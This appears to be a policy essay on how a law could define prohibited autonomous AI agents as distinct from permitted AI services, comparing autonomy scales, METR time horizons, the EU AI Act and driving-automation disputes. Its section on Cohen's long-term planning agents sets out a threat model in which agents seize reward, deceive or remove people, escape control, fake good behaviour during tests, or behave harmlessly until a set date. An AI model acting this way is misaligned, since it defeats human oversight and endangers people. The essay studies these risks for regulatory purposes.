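# Drawing an Enforceable Legal Line Between Permitted AI Services and Prohibited Autonomous Agents

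## Services, agents and what a legal line has to do

An AI service, such as a program that translates a letter, performs a bounded task on request and then stops. An AI agent, such as a program that a company leaves running to find new customers, pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and taking actions with limited human direction. Some proposals for living safely with advanced AI would permit services and forbid some or all agents. A law or treaty that does this must define which agents it prohibits, in terms that developers can follow, inspectors can check and courts can apply. Such a definition is hard to write because services and agents differ mostly by degree.

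### Drexler's services proposal

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the fullest case for a world of AI services. Much of the writing on AI risk at the time described superintelligence as a single machine with its own goals that improves itself until nobody can stop it. Drexler thought this picture left out most of the ways to build a very capable system. He called his alternative Comprehensive AI Services.

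Drexler argued that AI research and development consists of many separate tasks, such as finding a better training algorithm or designing a chip, and that none of them requires a system that can do everything. Developers can automate the tasks one at a time. AI tools would then help to build better AI tools, and progress could become very fast without any system rewriting itself. The collection of services as a whole would be general, because one of the services would be developing new ones. If such a collection can do anything a superintelligent agent could do, then in his view nobody has much practical reason to build the agent.

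Drexler's favourite example is translation. A translation system might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its task would still be to take in text, produce a translation and stop. More money, more computers or a longer life would not help it translate the page. Drexler extends the point to services that deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", however intelligent. Even a project as broad as curing cancer need not be assigned to one system as a single goal. Separate systems could model cells, run experiments and compare proposals, while people decide where the money goes and which trials may proceed.

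The proposal allows agents, and Drexler expects the services to supply stable agents with a set task, among other products. He defines services very loosely, as tasks performed to serve a client, which would cover almost anything an agent does for its owner. All the safety in the scheme comes from the services being "bounded", so a statute that used his definition of a service without the bounds would prohibit almost nothing.

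The arrangement is not obviously stable, because services that can build anything can also build a general, self-modifying agent. Drexler accepts this, and expects that someone will build one "unless actively prevented", given how many people want to. He proposes defence rather than a legal ban. Highly capable security services would rehearse attacks and countermeasures in simulation, be deployed before dangerous agents appear, and then watch for threatening physical capabilities and block them. This works only if the defences are in place first. A restriction on general agents could give the defenders time to prepare, even if it could not last for ever.

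Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, written after several months of conversations with Drexler, found it plausible that services would come first but doubted that they would last. He argued that many tasks do not split cleanly. To write his essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. Services that need the same faculties are more efficient to merge than to keep apart. Companies will also want to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive cannot improve on the AI's strategic advice, the firm no longer needs one, and it may end up with a single merged system told to maximise shareholder value, which Drexler agreed would be dangerous. Ngo argued that somebody would eventually build unified agents and that these would overtake the services.

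If he is right, a world of AI services can last only if autonomous agents are banned. But he also thought it unwise to count on a ban, since global coordination is hard and people are generally bad at it. Drexler was more hopeful. In Ngo's summary, Drexler thought services would make it much easier to prevent unbounded agents through coordination and surveillance, if the political will exists.

Events since 2019 have partly supported both Drexler and Ngo. Drexler expected translation, theorem proving and aircraft design to come from substantially distinct systems. Instead, a single large language model can now translate, write code and hold a conversation, much as Ngo's point about shared faculties would suggest. In his own favour, Drexler points out in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, covered by the newsletter Import AI (2026) on 19 January, that developers using these models combine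 several components, and that most "agentic" products organise work on set tasks. He still holds that no project, grand or narrow, needs "free-running agents pursuing open-ended objectives".

The merging of services into one model is the more awkward development for anyone drafting a law, because the same trained model can power both a lawful service and a prohibited agent. Banning the model would also eliminate the lawful service.

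### How a model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text, returns text, and does nothing more until someone calls it again. It keeps no memory between calls. A developer turns it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is ordinary software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues from the time of GPT-4, assigns this work to the "system deployer", who calls the model, routes its calls to tools and gives the user an interface. The loop runs roughly as follows.

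1. The scaffold sends the model the user's goal, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe as a response that triggers a tool to run. A tool call might name a catalogue search and supply the words "cake flour".
3. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the record.
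4. On a long job, the model also writes notes to a file, and the scaffold feeds them back later, when the full record has grown too long for the model to read.
5. The scaffold checks whether to stop. It stops if the model has given a final answer, if the job has hit a cap on steps, time or spending, or if a person has intervened. Otherwise it goes back to the first step.

A few settings in the scaffold make the difference between a service and an agent, and the model need not change. A developer can choose whether to require human approval before each tool runs and whether to cap the job at, say, ten steps. The developer can also delete the notes when the job ends or keep them for the next one, and provide one tool or hundreds.

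### Four dimensions and one purchasing assistant

Those settings correspond fairly closely to four dimensions along which agents vary. *Autonomy* is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. *Horizon* is how long a task, or how distant a goal, it can pursue. This depends on the model as well as the cap, since a weak model loses track of a long task even if the scaffold lets it continue. *Persistence* is whether the system keeps running, or keeps its memory and goals, between requests. *Scope* is the range of tasks, tools and accounts it can use.

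Shavit and colleagues show why the dimensions matter with a hypothetical case. A user who lives far from Japan tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The four variants that follow start from a much more limited assistant, and each raises one dimension while leaving the rest unchanged.

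| Version | Who approves a purchase | Length of one job | What it keeps between requests | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The user, every time | Minutes | Nothing | One grocer's site |
| High-autonomy | Nobody | Minutes | Nothing | One grocer's site |
| Long-horizon | The user, every time | Six weeks, to stock a café before it opens | Nothing | One grocer's site |
| Persistent | The user, every time | Minutes | Past orders and an instruction to check the pantry list each morning | One grocer's site |
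| Wide-scope | The user, every time | Minutes | Nothing | Any site, plus the user's email and bank card |

None of the five is very alarming. The high-autonomy version might buy forty dozen eggs, but it cannot buy a plane ticket, because the grocer does not sell them. The wide-scope version can find the ticket, but the user sees it before paying. The cheesecake accident requires both high autonomy and wide scope. A law that sets a separate limit on each dimension will therefore allow dangerous combinations if the limits are loose, or forbid all four harmless variants if they are tight.

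The dimensions also overlap. The persistent version checks the pantry list every morning, which takes a minute. Its developer would call this a series of very short jobs. A prosecutor looking at the same logs might call it one job with no end, which would make the horizon unlimited.

A legislature cannot borrow an accepted meaning of "agent", because there isn't one. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", next to Anthropic's, which depends on whether the language model directs its own process and use of tools. A system in which a camera recognises an empty shelf and a fixed script then reorders flour fits OpenAI's definition because it works independently, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's because no language model directs it. The base purchasing assistant fits Anthropic's definition because its model decides which searches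 to run, but it hardly acts independently when the user has to approve every basket.

Researchers mostly treat the difference between services and agents as a matter of degree, and some have proposed graded scales of autonomy. Shavit and colleagues see "no clear line" between agents and other AI systems, and divide what they call agenticness into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. Lassiter and Bent use five dimensions, of which consistency over time is the closest to persistence. Drexler also wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, although he wanted to rely heavily on the distinction.

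Speed also varies continuously, yet speed limits work tolerably. A legal line can be somewhat arbitrary and still be useful if it meets certain other requirements.

### What a legal definition has to do

Suppose a bill prohibits any AI system that takes more than fifty actions without a person's approval. The number is invented, but a drafter might choose one like it.

A definition has to give fair notice, so that a developer can tell before releasing a product whether it is permitted. The fifty-action limit does this reasonably well, once the bill settles what counts as an action, including whether opening a web page is one action or each click counts separately. Inspectors should also be able to check the definition against evidence they can get. A scaffold's logs would show the number of actions, if the developer keeps logs and has to hand them over. A ban on systems that "want" open-ended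 things would be much harder to check, since no log records what a system wants.

The fifty-action limit does not resist redesign. A developer can have the scaffold stop after forty-nine actions, save the notes and start a new run a second later. The product is then technically lawful, although it does exactly what it did before.

Finally, the definition will be over-inclusive, catching some things the law does not aim at, and under-inclusive, missing some things it does. A research assistant that opens sixty pages to answer one question exceeds the fifty-action limit but threatens nobody. The cheesecake assistant might need only five actions to buy its plane ticket, well under the limit. No definition avoids both errors, so a drafter can only hope to keep them tolerable, and how much error is tolerable depends on the potential harm. A legislature may accept losing many harmless products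 if one missed agent could cause a catastrophe, but it should not if the worst outcome is an unwanted plane ticket.

### Rules and standards

The fifty-action limit is a rule because it fixes the test in advance. If the bill instead prohibited AI systems that operate "without meaningful human control", that would be a standard, which leaves the judgment to an official or a court. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two by their costs. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out the content beforehand, while standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the adjudicator who later judges their conduct.

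If a rule costs *F* more to write than a standard but saves *s* each time somebody has to apply the law, the rule is cheaper overall once the law has been applied more than *F*/*s* times. With invented figures, a rule that costs $10 million more to draft and saves $1,000 in legal advice per product pays for itself after 10,000 products.

Agents are numerous, which favours a rule, but *n* includes only the applications that occur before the rule goes out of date. If developers rebuild their scaffolds every few months, the legislature may have to rewrite its fifty-action limit long before the limit has been applied often enough to justify the work of drafting it. A vaguer phrase about human control might remain usable through several such rewrites.

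Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily work out beforehand what it requires, whereas a standard gets its content only after they have acted. That delay could be serious with prohibited agents, because a court would first decide what "meaningful human control" means only after somebody had deployed a doubtful system. If the feared harm is irreversible, even a well-reasoned judgment would be of little use by then.

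Rules can be less crude than the fifty-action limit. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from when it supplies the detail. A more detailed rule might allow sixty page views but only one payment, and no payment above $100 without approval. This would allow the research assistant and probably block the plane ticket purchase, but the text would be longer and harder to follow. More detail helps less against redesign, because developers can see exactly how far they can go under any limit published in advance.

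Drafters also have to choose which property of a system the definition will test. An architecture-based definition classifies a system by how it is built or trained, but all five purchasing assistants could run on the same model. A capability-based definition classifies a system by what it can do, and a conduct-based definition by what it does in use and which steps a person approves.

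## Scales that grade an AI system's autonomy

Instead of writing its own definition of a prohibited agent, a legislature could ban every system above a chosen level on one of the scales researchers use to grade autonomy. The existing scales are not well suited to this, because two competent people may grade the same system differently and a higher level does not reliably mean more danger.

### The user's role as the measure

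In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade an agent's autonomy by what it leaves for its user to do. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. To show this, they hold the model, tools, computer and request constant and vary only the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Example (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
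| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any point | OpenAI Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off on consequential actions | Devin |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off | Voyager |

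The sample request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand. At level 4, the agent finds its own sources and datasets, and consults the user when it meets a login screen or needs a report format confirmed. At level 5, the agent produces the whole report, and the user can only stop it while it works.

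Some adjacent levels differ only slightly. A level 3 agent asks the user what a report should look like, whereas a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. A developer could probably move a product from one level to the other by rewording one question.

This scale gives the same level to purchasing assistants with very different access. The base version described earlier could reach only one grocer's site, but it chose its own searches and stopped only for approval of the basket. Its user is therefore an approver, which puts the assistant at level 4, although it is the most limited of the five. The wide-scope version, which has the user's email and bank card, is also at level 4. Feng and colleagues count access to tools as "agency", which they deliberately keep separate from autonomy. A law that banned agents from level 4 upwards would therefore ban even the base version.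 If the ban started at level 5, it would permit the assistant with the bank card but prohibit Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft.

Feng and colleagues themselves doubt that the difference between levels 4 and 5 always matters. They point out that a level 4 agent that can earn money as soon as its user clicks "approve" is about as risky as a level 5 agent that earns the money on its own.

### Four grades instead of one

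*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades a system from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without outside direction. *Efficacy* is how much the system can change its surroundings, graded by both the strength of its effects and whether it acts in a simulation, through people or directly on physical things. *Goal complexity* ranges from pursuing one simple aim to generating its own goals. *Generality* is the range of tasks the system can handle.

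Generality is close to scope, and goal complexity is closely related to horizon. Persistence has no counterpart, so an assistant that retains nothing from one day to the next could have the same profile as one that has kept the same goals for a year.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profiled four systems, including AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Waymo's driverless car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
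|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude receive the same autonomy grade, although AlphaGo can only place stones on a board and Claude can operate a computer. A ban on systems with an autonomy grade of 4 or more would cover the driverless taxi but not Claude. The drafter could exempt the taxi by also requiring a generality grade of 3 or more, but the ban would then cover none of the four systems. Using several dimensions lets a drafter define a ban more precisely, but each one adds another grade to argue about in court.

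The efficacy grid is especially hard to apply to software agents. A program that wires money through a bank's interface is not in a simulation, doesn't act through a person and touches nothing physical, so it has no obvious place on the grid. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude at 3 by describing it as acting mainly through people, with some capacity to act more directly. They present the grid as a rough guide, which seems fair, but a court would need more than a rough guide to uphold a ban.

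### One system at two levels

Researchers also disagree about whether autonomy means what a system *can* do unaided or what its developer *lets* it do unaided. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) takes the first view and defines autonomy as "how complex a task an agent can reliably handle without human assistance". It derives a task's complexity from the layers of smaller steps in its workflow. To check this measure, the researchers had a language model compare tasks at neighbouring levels. The model rated the supposedly harder task as more complex in 82.6% of the comparisons, so the order of roughly one pair in six was wrong or at least doubtful.

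Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background, unsupervised. They rate its autonomy as high, but it would rank near the bottom of the task scale because it can only do arithmetic. A first-rate coding model that has to ask before every command would rank high on the task scale and low on autonomy.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that sent email, managed files and ran shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. Yet the study placed them at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5 that Mirsky (2025) proposed in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*. Level 3 requires an agent to notice when a task is beyond it and hand control back to a person, and these agents could not do so reliably.

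The same failing raises these agents' level on Feng's scale. If an agent sends email without asking and often fails to stop when it should, its owner can do little except watch, which suggests level 4 and arguably level 5. A ban on "level 3 and above" would therefore exempt these agents under Mirsky's scale because they misjudge their own limits, and prohibit them under Feng's partly for the same reason.

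The scales also use the same terms differently. Lassiter and Bent compare Feng's scale with an older one by Morris and colleagues, in which "consultant" is level 2 and "collaborator" is level 3. Feng puts "collaborator" at level 2 and "consultant" at level 3, because Feng's terms describe the user's role and Morris's describe the AI's. Morris also reserves the word "agent" for level 5, while Feng applies it to all five levels.

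One remedy is to keep two scales and specify which one the law restricts. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) offers organisations that deploy agents two such scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what the organisation permits it to do.

### Scoring the code

Whichever scale a legislature adopts, an inspector has to get the level from some kind of evidence. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried reading the scaffold's code without running it. They worked with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents, and scored applications as lower, middle or higher on five attributes:

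- the actions available, from conversation only, through a fixed set of tools, to running arbitrary code
- the environment, and how tightly it confines the agent
- orchestration, meaning whether the sequence of steps is fixed, bounded or open-ended
- how often the agent consults a person
- how much of its activity a person can observe

An inspector can easily find some evidence of a system's autonomy. AutoGen, for example, has a setting for human input with three values, "always", "terminate" and "never". Three researchers scored ten applications and found that eight could run arbitrary code and seven never consulted the user. GPT-Academic always consulted the user but scored "higher" for its actions, its environment and its open-ended orchestration. A single overall grade would not have shown that difference.

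The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was similar for human consultation (0.65) but poor for actions (0.30), the attribute that most bans would target. It is hard to tell from AutoGen code what an application can do, because developers write their own tools or bring in other frameworks.

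Even the human-input setting can be misleading. When it is set to "always", the agent may still continue after a delay if the developer has set an automatic reply. An application can also have one agent that talks to the user while a dozen sub-agents work without asking anyone. Cihon and colleagues leave open whether an agent that seeks approval after several searches is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click.

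Feng and colleagues object that code shows too little about how people and agents interact. They would instead test the agent on set tasks, first with no help and then with increasing user involvement, until its success rate reaches a threshold. The amount of help it needed would determine its level. This would reveal behaviour that can't be seen in the code, but it would also make the rating depend on capability again. A reckless and incompetent agent needs a lot of help to reach the threshold, so it could be rated less autonomous than a careful and competent one.

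### Time horizons

The best-known measure in this area is the 50% time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time.

METR pays skilled professionals to complete most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. It then puts the model in a scaffold, runs it six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has roughly this form, where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer:

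*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. METR also reports 80% horizons, which are shorter, so a law would have to specify which horizon applies.

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. A legislator could easily misread it as how long an agent can run by itself, which METR says on the page it does not measure. AI agents typically finish tasks several times faster than people do. METR would also count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so the persistent purchasing assistant would have a horizon of minutes, however many years it ran. A model with a two-hour horizon also can't necessarily do every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of around that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed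 results on the rest.

METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 130.8 days since 2023. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks hard enough to test it properly. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

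Suppose a law had banned every system with a 50% horizon above 40 hours, a normal working week. Take 12 hours as the frontier on 20 February 2026, when METR added Opus 4.6 to its list. The time until ordinary progress reaches the limit is

130.8 × log₂(40/12) ≈ 227 days,

or early October 2026. If the true horizon in February was 5.3 hours, the date moves to March 2027, and if it was 66 hours, Opus 4.6 was already over the limit.

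Doubling the limit to 80 hours keeps it ahead of the frontier for only another 131 days. To keep it ahead for two years, the legislature would have had to set the limit at roughly 575 hours, or 14 working weeks, which is about 48 times the horizon on the day of the vote.

This limit would go from banning nothing to banning every leading model within months. A supporter could reply that the limit is meant to be reached, since a ban is supposed to stop the next systems, but it would also ban the lawful services that run on those models. METR measures a model in a scaffold chosen to bring out its abilities, but a company might use the same model only to translate letters.

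The measurements could be wrong in ways that matter to a court. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves were less stable. If the human timings contained a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, which would move the date in the example above by about five months.

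Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Progress from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours. A legal limit of ten minutes would have separated models that hardly differed.

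METR has since added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). The update also covers work that requires judgment, at which models remain weaker than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). A horizon measured on software is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model would run a business.

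An evaluation also takes METR at least one or two weeks, and METR doesn't promise to cover every model. In August 2026 its page had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A regulator could pay for more testing, but until the results came in, nobody could say whether those models were legal.

### The EU AI Act

Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The Act sets no minimum or maximum level. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) interprets the phrase as covering the whole range, from systems that need confirmation for every action to those that carry out long tasks alone.

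The Act doesn't define "agent". Nannini and colleagues consider this deliberate, because the legislature wanted a definition it would not have to rewrite with each new design. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are enough to cover agents, but describes the Commission's thinking on the subject as "only preliminary".

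Autonomy does count when the Commission makes one decision, whether to designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The Commission can consider the model's autonomy and use of tools, but this is one factor for officials to weigh and is not tied to a number.

The Act can work without an autonomy threshold because most of its duties depend on other factors, which Nannini and colleagues list as the field in which an agent works, the outside actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter reads every ranking, while a coding agent usually isn't, even if it works all night unattended. A law that prohibits agents *because* they are autonomous would have to specify how much autonomy is prohibited.

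### Whether autonomy comes in levels at all

Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that all scales of autonomy levels rest on a mistake. A chatbot produces text in a single pass, while an agent's scaffold runs the model in a loop. They consider this a structural change, and say that gradually removing human supervision does not turn a chatbot into an agent. They add that regulators who reserve "agentic" for levels 4 and 5 give a safe harbour to level 3 systems, which already have the loop and the tools.

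The scales are right that the loop is a real feature of the software, and an inspector can look for it. The loop also explains why a large model that only writes text may be harmless while a small, old model with a loop and write access to a database is not. A law that regulates "the most advanced models" would cover the first and miss the second.

The loop makes a poor legal line, though. All five purchasing assistants have one, so a ban on loops would forbid the harmless assistants along with the dangerous combination of high autonomy and wide scope. It would also miss some systems that act without a loop. For example, a model could read the morning's news once and output "sell", and a fixed script could then sell a fund's shares. The ban wouldn't cover this system because the model runs only once.

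Osmond and Jego's account also depends on degrees of autonomy. Their proposed definition of an agentic system includes "minimal human intervention", so somebody has to decide how much intervention counts as minimal. They want regulators to look at tool permissions, access to data and the limits on the loop, all of which a developer can increase or reduce. For example, a developer can raise a loop's cap from three steps to three thousand without changing its structure.

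A drafter can use the loop to determine whether a system is an agent, which helps in deciding who has to keep logs or register a product. To decide which agents to prohibit, the drafter still has to choose a point along a range of autonomy.

### How carmakers chose their own levels

Levels of autonomy have their longest legal record in driving. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) defines six levels, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted for their own scale. At Level 0 the driver does everything, and Level 1 adds a single form of automated assistance. A Level 2 car combines several automated functions, such as steering and speed control, while the driver stays engaged. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, with a driver ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver within set conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

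The SAE standard assigns a car's level, including whether it is Level 2 or Level 3, according to the manufacturer's design intent, and provides no test to measure it. Two disputes in California show the consequences.

California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles, which its law defined by their capability to drive without a person's active physical control or monitoring. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving test cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit. A trained employee sat behind each wheel and watched the road. Uber argued that its cars, like a Tesla on Autopilot, were not "autonomous" because they could not yet drive without monitoring. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week, and Uber moved them to Arizona.

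Design intent counted against Uber here. A prototype of a driverless car does not count as a driver-assistance feature merely because an employee is supervising it, and the same is true under the SAE standard.

Tesla benefited from the same principle. In letters to the department in late 2020, it said the city-driving feature of its "Full Self-Driving" software was Level 2 because the driver had to supervise it at all times. It expected the finished version to remain at Level 2. Meanwhile, its chief executive, Elon Musk, was telling the public that full autonomy was close. At Level 2, Tesla did not need a testing permit or have to file the reports that permit holders filed on collisions and test-driver takeovers.

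Uber and Tesla both had cars that steered themselves through city traffic while a person watched. Uber needed a permit and Tesla didn't, largely because of what each company intended its car to become. The main evidence of Tesla's intention was a letter Tesla itself wrote.

In Britain, officials make the decision. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving car needs authorisation before it goes on the road, and the person in charge is not criminally liable for the way it drives while it is driving itself. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes five levels for AI agents on this model, with liability moving from users to developers as the level rises. Interface hopes that developers would respond by building proper approval steps and overrides, though it admits that putting the levels into practice is a key challenge.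 Tesla's example suggests that developers could more easily respond by describing their products as lower-level.

Mistakes also do less harm in a liability scheme than under a ban. If a court rates an agent one level too high, the wrong company pays for some damage, whereas under a ban the same error would outlaw a product.

Feng's scale has the same weakness as the SAE's, because it defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is *designed* to operate without its user. Suppose a company sells a purchasing assistant whose terms of service require the customer to review every basket, but the assistant treats ten seconds of silence as approval. The stated design makes the customer an approver, which puts the product at level 4. Most customers will be doing something else when the basket appears, so in use the product is close to level 5. Customers who can switch off approvals may also do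 so. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify an agent's level, but a certifier would have to observe what happens during those ten seconds, because the terms of service alone would put the product at level 4.

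## Defining prohibited agents by how they are built

An architecture-based definition doesn't use levels, so an inspector would study code and training records instead of asking how closely customers watch their baskets. The best-known proposal of this kind is *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a short article in *Science*. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists, helped write it.

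### Long-term planning agents

The article targets the "long-term planning agent". According to the definition that the host of the Center for AI Policy's podcast read to Michael Cohen in September 2024, this is an algorithm "designed to produce plans" that ranks one plan above another when it expects the first to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon".

Cohen's main example is a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward, a number its developers supply as feedback. The reward has to reach the agent somehow, for instance through a score that a person types into a computer. Cohen argues that an agent that understands the world at least as well as people do would consider whether seizing the computer earns more reward than doing the work. If it could test this without giving up much reward, it would find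 that it does. People would then be a threat to the agent, because they could take the computer back or switch it off, and removing them would raise its expected reward. Some risk of interruption would always remain, so the agent would always gain a little by using more energy to protect itself.

Other long-term goals create much the same incentive. An agent that plans to raise a company's profits over ten years will achieve little if somebody switches it off in the second year. Cohen and colleagues conclude that long-term planning agents in general have reason to deceive people and escape their control.

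The most doubtful part of this argument is the inference that agents trained with reward will be motivated by it. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that fed them pleasant experiences forever, and Cohen concedes that nobody knows what feature of human development makes them refuse. If training produced agents that cared about the work rather than the reward, the argument would be much weaker. Cohen thinks this unlikely in very capable agents, because an agent that is open-minded about where reward comes from will probably get more of it.

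Cohen thinks developers can't settle such a question by testing, as they normally would, because a real test would give the agent a chance to escape, and it might succeed. A simulated chance works only while the agent believes it is real, and an agent that recognises the simulation has reason to behave well until it is released. He expects such simulations could work for years, and be the subject of hundreds of papers, before failing on the first agent able to recognise them. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds the simpler case of an agent that acts harmlessly until a set date, by which time its developer has deployed it.

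Cohen and colleagues therefore want to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. If no test is both safe and informative, the ban has to apply before the system exists. Cohen would relax it as the science improved. He accepts that some of these agents would be harmless, or even "magnificent", but says nobody yet understands how to make them.

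In the March talk *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) listed some ways of training safer agents. They include pessimism, which means judging a plan by its worst plausible outcome, and myopia, which means pursuing only near-term reward. All of them seem to make the system less capable. Cohen concluded that countries will have to coordinate, but it also follows that developers will look for designs that keep the capability and fall just outside the definition of a prohibited agent.

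### Reading the definition as a statute

Taken literally, the definition covers a good deal of old software. A program that schedules an airline's fleet for the next ten years produces plans and prefers the cheaper ones over a long horizon. It is harmless, and Cohen and colleagues would exempt it because it is not "sufficiently capable". That qualifier, which concerns a system's ability rather than how it is built, is mostly what separates dangerous systems from harmless ones.

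Cohen suggested a threshold of training compute, the number of calculations used to train a system, as one rough proxy for capability. He put it first at "10 to the 20 something" and then at "maybe 10 to the 30 something". The second figure could be anywhere from ten times to many billions of times the first. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* argues for looking at how autonomously agents operate instead. A training threshold would also miss planning done after training, such as when a developer lets a system compare thousands of plans before acting.

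The word "long" also needs a number. Developers of reinforcement learning agents often set a discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. With a factor of 0.9 per day, a reward 30 days away counts for 0.9³⁰, or about 4% of its full value. A statute could cap the factor, and an inspector could find it in the training code. But the cap might not work. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a post on designing short-sighted systems, cites work by Krueger and colleagues in which short-term incentives and a discount factor of zero did not fully remove the incentive for longer-term behaviour. The post also suggests that a fixed limit on how far ahead a system may plan should help, but offers no way to set that limit.

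Cohen has designed an agent, Boxed Myopic AI, whose time horizon an inspector could more or less observe. It works in a sealed room with one person and is trained to pursue only the reward from the current session. To leave, the person presses a button that ends the session before the door opens, so nothing that happens outside can earn the agent any reward. A law could describe that arrangement quite precisely. Few businesses would buy such an agent, though, because it couldn't carry out tasks outside the room, such as placing an order.

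The phrase "designed to" reintroduces the problem that Tesla exploited. A general-purpose language model can plan, but its developer can truthfully describe planning as one of its many uses.

### Scientist AI and the permitted side

A drafter could instead describe what is allowed and prohibit the rest, at least above some level of capability. Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate people, because a better imitator is just more like a person. Few developers would benefit, because he counts a language model as a reinforcement learner once it has had any training from human feedback. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues were also more cautious about imitation in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). A system that copied human goals might also copy self-preservation, and it could run many instances of itself in parallel, which no person can do.

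The proposed alternative, Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model generates causal theories to explain a body of data and gives each theory a probability. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is correct. Given the question "Will this drug lower blood pressure?" and the answer "yes", it might return 0.7, and would then take no further action.

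Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control requires intelligence, goal-directedness and what they call affordances, meaning ways to act on the world. They keep the intelligence, restrict the affordances to reporting a probability, and try to eliminate goal-directedness through several features of the design:

- The training objective is fixed and has no feedback loop with the outside world, so changing the world cannot improve the system's score.
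- Each consistent question has one correct probability, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effects.
- The system keeps no memory between queries.
- A user can stipulate in the question that the answer will have no influence on events, to avoid self-fulfilling predictions.

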